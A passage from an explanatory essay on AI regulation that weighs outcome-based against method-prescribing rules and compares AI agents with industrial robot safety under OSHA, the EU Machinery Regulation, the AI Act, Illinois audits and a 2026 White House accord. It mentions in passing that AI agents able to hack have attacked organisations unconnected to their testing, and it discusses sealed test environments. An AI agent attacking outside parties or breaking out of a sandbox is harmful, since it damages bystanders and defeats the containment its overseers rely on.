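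Funders can change these rewards fairly directly, though a grant doesn't make companies use the research it pays for. In 2023, the US National Science Foundation and the philanthropic funders Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures set up a programme for research on the safety of systems that learn, and its grant holders formed the core of the workshop.

### The case against heavy requirements

Some people who accept that agents can be dangerous still think heavy requirements would be a mistake. They argue, in part, that nobody yet knows which safeguards work, so a law would turn today's guesses into obligations. OpenAI wrote most of its original Preparedness Framework in December 2023. By August 2026, eWeek reports, the company considered it obsolete for models that can hack on their own. A statute from 2023 might have become outdated just as quickly, and it would have been harder to replace.

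The history of robots offers some support. In 1987, OSHA did not recommend laser sensors for detecting people, because laboratories were still testing their reliability. The laser scanner that protects workers from the castings arm is now standard equipment. If OSHA had made its 1987 advice a rigid law, factories might have kept their fences for decades longer than necessary. OSHA avoided this by allowing such sensors wherever a specific analysis showed they were suitable.

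Delaying deployment also harms people. Robots take over repetitive or hazardous jobs, so a rule that kept them out of a factory would leave people doing that work. Similarly, holding back an agent that can find security flaws in hospital software could let criminals find them first.

Another worry is that heavy requirements protect companies that are already large. eWeek argues that the cost of monitoring will make it harder for newcomers to build a leading model. The argument is stronger for staff costs than for computing costs. A computing overhead of 20 per cent grows with the amount of work, so a small laboratory pays less than a large one. But if a rule required a security effort on the scale of Anthropic's 150 engineers, a start-up with 40 employees couldn't comply. Large companies would also have lawyers to interpret the rule and time to advise the people writing it.

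Finally, people who don't expect AI to cause a catastrophe may resist safeguards that advocates present as a way to prevent one. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh warn that this can happen when people present AI safety as mainly about human extinction. A company that dismisses the risk of extinction might still want to cap what its payment agent can spend.

These objections are strongest against rules that prescribe a method. A rule can instead require a result and let developers choose how to achieve it. For example, it could require that a test environment described as sealed make no outside connections. Such a rule wouldn't become obsolete when somebody invented a better sandbox, and a small company could meet it as easily as a large one. Rules can also vary with the danger. The 2025 robot standard accepts a lower performance level for arms that are light, weak and slow, and an AI law could exempt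 models that can't do much damage.

The argument that it is too early to adopt these measures has become harder to make since the summer of 2026, because AI agents have attacked organisations that had nothing to do with testing them. Justifying a rule against such attacks doesn't require predicting what future machines will be able to do.

### What the law requires

Law has played a smaller part in robot safety than one might expect. OSHA lists the main robot standards for employers, but these are consensus standards, not OSHA regulations. The standards director of the robot industry's trade association writes in a WorkplacePub article that the law often doesn't require companies to follow them. Law and standards are more closely linked in the European Union, where harmonised standards such as ISO 10218 carry a legal presumption of conformity.

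The EU's new Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces the Machinery Directive. It covers machines, such as robots, and safety components, which can consist entirely of software. It doesn't cover an ordinary software agent that pays invoices. Makers must protect a machine's control system against deliberate tampering as well as faults. If a safety component's behaviour evolves through machine learning, an outside body must assess it before sale. A learned controller that moves the castings arm wouldn't trigger this assessment if a conventional scanner and circuit provided the protective stop. Designers can't legally sell a machine that fails to meet the regulation.

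The EU's AI Act does cover software. It requires risk management, human oversight and protection against attack for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants. These are design requirements too, but they have not yet taken effect. An amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*). The European Commission had argued for a delay partly because the technical standards that companies would follow weren't ready, which is a version of the argument that requirements are premature. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models already have separate duties to assess and reduce serious risks.

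Illinois is due to require audits from 2028. An audit compares what a company does with rules or promises. It can reveal that a developer has broken its own safety policy, but it constrains a model's design only if the policy does.

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is weaker still, because it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that President Trump and the heads of six technology companies agreed on internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee for safety.

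| Measure | Does it bind designers? |
|---|---|
| EU Machinery Regulation | Yes, for machines and safety components, from January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Yes, for listed uses, from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Illinois audits | Only indirectly, through outside scrutiny from 2028 |
| White House accord | No, it is voluntary |

Earlier voluntary promises left large gaps. Ee and colleagues examined the commitments that leading AI companies made to the White House in July 2023 and found room for stronger governance, for pre-release reviews that depended on the results of risk assessments, and for monitoring and incident response after release. The new accord deals with governance, but it would do little for an outside company whose systems an agent had damaged, because that company couldn't sue anyone for breaking the accord.

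None of these four measures would require the company with the payment agent to cap the agent's spending. The company might add a cap because its bank insists, or because it has read about what happened to someone else. The maker of the castings arm, however, will have to protect the arm's controls if it wants to sell in Europe after January.
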